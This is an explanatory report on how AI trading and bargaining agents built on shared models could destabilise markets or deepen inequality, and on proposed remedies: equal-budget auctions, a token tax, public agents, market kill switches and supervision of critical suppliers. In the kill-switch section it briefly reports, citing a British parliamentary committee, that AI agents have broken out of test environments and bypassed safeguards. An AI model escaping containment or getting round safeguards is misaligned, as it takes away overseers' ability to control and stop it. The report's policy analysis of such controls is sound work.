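Agents built on the same model can still behave differently if they have different goals, information or instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposite goals in a negotiation. A pension fund that will not need its money for 30 years can hold shares through a crash that forces an investor who bought with borrowed money to sell. Even with identical instructions, the language models in the European Central Bank's fund-run experiment split between staying in the fund and leaving it when the right choice was unclear.

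In an extreme example from the forecasting study, researchers told some of the agents to bet against the truth, and the correlation between their errors and those of the honest agents fell to −0.33. Instructions can evidently outweigh the similarities between two copies of a model. But this method works by making some agents wrong on purpose, so it is not a way to make markets safer.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) proposes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio with a different aim, using ordinary calculation programs that do not depend on a language model. Programs that use different methods will usually produce different portfolios, even if the same model runs them. The paper still warns that the shared model could turn 21 seemingly different methods into "a single hidden bet", especially when the agents judge each other's work. It recommends running the agents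 on models from several developers.

Giving agents different goals does not correct a false belief they share. Suppose a cautious investor's agent and a bold investor's agent both misread a company's accounts and conclude that it will soon run out of cash. The cautious agent sells everything and the bold one sells half. Variety helps in that case only if some agents have other evidence, or a model that reads the accounts correctly, and their owners have enough money to buy what the rest are selling.

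## Proposals for equal budgets, taxes and emergency stops

In ordinary markets, what an agent can buy depends on how rich its owner is. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same budget for some of the things agents need.

### An auction with equal budgets

The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to work out how to divide resources equally. In the DeepMind version, users keep whatever agents they have, and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets or a place near the front of a queue. Each user receives the same amount of a special currency, which the organisers could top up from time to time. An agent bids more for what its user wants more, and may need the user's approval for a large bid.

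Suppose Priya and Tom each get 100 credits. Priya is making an animated film, which takes a lot of computing, while Tom is studying house prices and mostly needs a private database. The auction offers 100 hours of computing and 100 database searches, and divides each in proportion to the bids.

| | Priya bids | Tom bids | Price | Priya gets | Tom gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80 credits | 20 credits | 1 credit per hour | 80 hours | 20 hours |
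| Database | 20 credits | 80 credits | 1 credit per search | 20 searches | 80 searches |

Dworkin considers an auction fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's purchases and unspent currency than their own. Unspent currency counts because someone who buys little today can buy more later. Priya could have used her 100 credits to buy exactly what Tom bought but chose something else, so she does not envy him. The same is true for any number of users who have equal budgets, face the same prices and bid for what they really want.

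Now suppose they use their own money, and Tom has $900 and Priya has $100. If they divide it between computing and searches as before, Priya gets about 31 hours of computing and three searches, while Tom gets 69 hours and 97 searches, so she would happily swap with him.

The main objection, which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves, is that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget or do more with what it buys. Suppose the auction sells the computing in two lots of 50 hours. Priya's agent spends all 80 of its computing credits on the morning lot. Tom's more capable agent waits for the evening, when it expects little competition, and buys the evening lot for 20 credits. Both now have 50 hours, but Tom also has 80 searches to Priya's 20, so the auction fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal.

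The test can miss the other advantage completely. If Tom's agent gets twice as much work out of an hour of computing as Priya's, she still has no reason to want his bundle, because her agent would use his hours no more efficiently than her own. The auction therefore passes the test even though Tom keeps his lead.

Equal budgets would still weaken the endowment channel, in which a richer trader buys better information and so gets even richer. A winner could not use last month's profits to outbid everyone for next month's computing. But this works only if people can't freely exchange ordinary money for agent currency. Otherwise, Tom could buy more credits with his $900.

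People who have no agent, or don't want one bidding for them, would also need another way to get a share. If Tom's research would do far more good than Priya's film, equal budgets may give up some of that benefit, a loss known as the price of fairness. Tomašev and colleagues propose the auction but do not test it. It addresses inequality but would do little about instability.

### A tax on the use of models

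A government could instead let the market run and tax it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens (words or parts of words) that a model handles for a customer. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it bills for tokens. The tax would go to the customer's country, so Greece or Argentina could collect it even if the model ran on servers in the United States. Small AI companies would be exempt. The main purpose is to protect public revenue if AI takes over paid work, because governments get much of their money from taxing wages.

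The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax due. It would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge for the average number of tokens that type of model uses. As a last resort, the developer would have to show auditors how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so for now the tax would depend on the third. Developers are likely to resist that method because it exposes their trade secrets. Some developers also own the cloud their models run on, so they would be checking their own token counts.

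A developer could cheat by splitting the same text into fewer tokens when it reports to the government, or by secretly using a cheaper model than the one it declares. Reasoning models also generate long reasoning text before they answer, which an outside auditor may not see. A firm could avoid the system by running an open-weight model on its own machines, since it would buy no tokens. To catch such firms, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips.

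For markets, though, the biggest gap is the deliberate exemption of services that one business sells to another. The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A trading fund would therefore probably avoid the tax on its agents, while a household would have to pay it. The household in the Project Deal example saved $360 a year with a better agent that cost $240. A 10% tax on the agent would cut the household's net gain from $120 to $96. On its own, the tax could increase inequality between households and firms, and whether it reduced inequality overall would depend on how the government spent the money.

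The revenue might also shrink quickly, because the token tax that Irwin and colleagues describe is a percentage of the price. If the price of a job fell 13-fold in a year, as in Epoch AI's estimate, a tax of $10 would fall to 77 cents. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computing partly because developers keep finding ways to produce the same text with less computing, which would reduce a computing tax but leave the number of tokens unchanged. A fixed charge per token would prevent revenue from falling with prices, but it would be largest relative to price for the cheapest models, which poorer users are more likely to choose.

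Irwin and colleagues also discuss the risk that AI companies would move abroad or pass the cost on to customers who can barely afford the service. The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. To address these risks, they propose that countries introduce the tax together, and only when AI profits become very large. Nothing in the proposal would make markets more stable. They don't estimate how much the tax would raise or whom it would hurt, and want economists to simulate this first.

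### A decent agent for everyone

Irwin and colleagues list measures that could supplement a token tax, including making AI a public utility. The government could, for example, provide or pay for a baseline agent so that nobody had to bargain without a reasonably good one.

The evidence for a public agent is indirect but fairly encouraging. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted far more loss-making contracts than the middle group, so moving people from a very bad agent to a mediocre one could prevent most of the worst deals. It would not make outcomes equal, since Haiku users in Project Deal still got worse prices than Opus users. A public agent would also have to improve every year, or the gap would widen again.

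Muse's cheaper paid plan costs $20 a month, so providing it to 50 million adults would cost $12 billion a year. A government could surely negotiate a lower price, and it might not need to pay for everyone, because Muse is already free for most users. The government might do more good by setting a minimum standard for free agents, particularly a requirement that they recommend what is best for the user.

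A single public agent could make instability worse by putting 50 million people on the same model. Vouchers that let people choose among agents would help with outages and encourage competition. They would help less with shared mistakes, because different models often make the same ones.

### What a kill switch would have to do

None of these measures could stop a crash that had already started. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' goals could include public ones. She raised both as questions for research and proposed no design.

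Some of that research has begun. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are working on a simulated market in which language models manage investment portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes plans to compare the models with programs that follow fixed rules, and to look for conditions that make agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS announced the project in June and lists it as ongoing, so the project cannot yet show whether any particular safeguard works.

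An ordinary circuit breaker needs only price data. A switch for stopping faulty agents would also have to distinguish a fault from a sensible reaction to bad news, since prices fall in both cases. Because serious faults are presumably rare, even a good detector could raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a serious fault occurs on one trading day in 1,000, and an alarm catches 95% of faults but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it would raise about ten false alarms and one real one, so if every alarm stopped trading, about ten of the eleven halts would be mistakes.

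An emergency stop also requires someone to decide what to switch off. A developer can disable a model for all its customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June. But that would also stop agents that do useful work unrelated to trading, and it would not affect open-weight models running on a firm's own computers. An exchange could instead refuse orders from agents, if traders labelled them honestly. It would need a rule for orders that an agent prepares but a conventional program sends.

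A switch at the exchange does not rely on the agent to obey. This is an advantage because AI agents have recently broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes. The committee, made up of British MPs, lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

Stopping only the agents could make a crash worse. In the earlier feedback example, a 1% fall triggers $200 million of sales, and $400 million of sales pushes the price down by 1%, so *f* is 0.5. Suppose agents account for half of the triggered sales and three quarters of the offers to buy. Switching them off cuts the triggered sales to $100 million. If the market's ability to absorb sales shrinks in line with the offers, $100 million of sales is now enough to push the price down by 1%. *f* rises to 1, and each fall causes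 another just as large. Pausing trading for everyone avoids this problem because nobody can sell into the thinner market.

But a general pause prevents people from selling when they need to. A fund that owes its customers $10 million by the evening and cannot sell shares may have to sell bonds instead, which spreads the fall to the bond market. Traders who see a halt coming also have a reason to sell before it starts, as critics thought investors did in China in January 2016. A halt stops agents that are working properly as well as faulty ones, including any that would have helped correct the mistaken prices by buying.

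The switch could also stop agents partway through a set of trades. A fund's agent might buy $50 million of shares and plan to sell futures a second later, so that a market-wide fall would cost the fund little. If the switch stops the agent between the two trades, the fund holds the shares without that protection. The rules would have to let people close such positions by hand and specify whether the exchange cancels orders the agents have already placed.

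The best evidence on emergency stops comes from existing circuit breakers. Their results are mixed, and they don't show that anyone could identify and isolate bad agents during a crash. Frequent batch auctions would make a very short pause part of normal trading, so nobody would have a reason to rush to trade before it. All of these stops address instability and would affect inequality only by chance, for example if a halt prevented small investors from selling after large ones had sold.

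### Supervising the shared suppliers

A trading halt also does not help when a cloud provider fails and customers cannot pay by card. To reduce the risk of such failures, Britain has begun to supervise critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. A 2023 law lets the Treasury decide which suppliers qualify. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set and enforce rules for them, demand information and carry out investigations (HM Treasury, 2024).

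The government was slow to use these powers. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to companies the Treasury has designated, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* points out, and the Treasury designated none for 18 months. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Its chair, Meg Hillier, complained in April that the powers over suppliers were "sitting unused", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. Breeden rejected the charge against the Bank and pointed to its research on AI risks. The Treasury was responsible for designating suppliers, and a minister there said she was still gathering evidence.

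The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle groups. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list because other financial institutions use its Aladdin software to manage investments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. The Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

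There is little evidence yet on whether supervision works. Designation did not prevent Google's London outage three months after Google was designated, or Microsoft's email outage four months after Microsoft was. But a supplier can hardly rebuild its backup systems in three months, and nobody knows how many faults the new rules will prevent later. Supervision covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own choice of suppliers.

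The rules may help most by exposing hidden dependence. From 2027, financial firms must give regulators more detail about the outside companies they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If ten banks each name a different backup supplier, but all ten suppliers rent the same Google data centre, regulators would have a better chance of noticing before the data centre fails.

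They could then press for backups that are really separate. The payment processor Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once so that it can continue when one fails. If two clouds are each down for 24 hours a year, independently of each other, they will be down together for only about four minutes a year on average. If the same faulty software runs on both, they could be down together for the full 24 hours. Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backups, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. She also suggested letting one institution take over another's basic functions in an emergency, an idea she took from a Ukrainian scheme launched in 2022.

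The European Union has similar rules under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Its financial supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025, eight months before Britain's, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. By July 2026 they had designated 19. A supplier such as Bloomberg, which works in many countries, wants regulators to coordinate their requirements.

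Both are mainly about keeping services running. A language model could be available every minute of the year and still lead thousands of agents to misread the same company's accounts. To reduce that risk, supervisors would have to test how similar the agents' decisions are, which is closer to what Project Logos is trying to measure. Supervision also does little about inequality. It could even strengthen the largest suppliers if banks treated designation as a sign of quality and moved more work to the designated companies.
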